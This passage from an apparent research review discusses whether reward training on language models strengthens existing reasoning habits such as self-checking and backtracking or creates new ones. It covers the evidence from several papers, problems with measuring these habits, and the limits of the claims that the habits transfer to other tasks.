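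*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) provides evidence that a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from reward training. In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, Qwen-2.5-3B already tended to check its work and backtrack, and it gained far more from reward training than Llama-3.2-3B, which did these things much less often. Models that had lacked these habits also improved substantially after a small amount of extra training on them. This result makes it more likely that the habits caused the difference between the models, and it suggests that reward training works partly by strengthening existing habits. It does not by itself show that the strengthened habits carry over to other tasks.

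*Critique-GRPO* counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a model that checks its work ten times gets the same count as one that checks once. Models can also write about backtracking without doing it. In the Wikipedia game, they often wrote that they were in a loop and then continued around it. It is better to count an agent's actions, as the DeLoop experiments did with repeated calls.

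It is also hard to tell a new routine from one that was rare before training. Suppose an untrained model backtracks successfully in 2% of its attempts. The chance of seeing this in three attempts is only 6%, so the routine would probably look new after training. In 100 attempts, the chance rises to 87%. A test for new routines therefore needs many attempts by the original model, ideally in the unseen environment.

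Meta-TTL is the clearest case of drawing out existing abilities, because neither model's weights change. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a less clear case, describes a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action instead of choosing actions. Reward training on computer-terminal data alone raised its score from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search. Because the formats differ, the paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond. But gains appeared within ten training steps, so it seems more likely that the model started using knowledge it already had than that it learned this from terminal data.

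*State2State* (2026) trains agents to act on this kind of knowledge by rewarding them for returning to situations they reached while exploring, so nobody has to write tasks. This generally improved performance, and the paper reports promising transfer between environments. However, the tests covered household chores and school science, which share many actions, so an agent that had learned to open containers and pick things up could do better in both without having learned anything new about how to explore.
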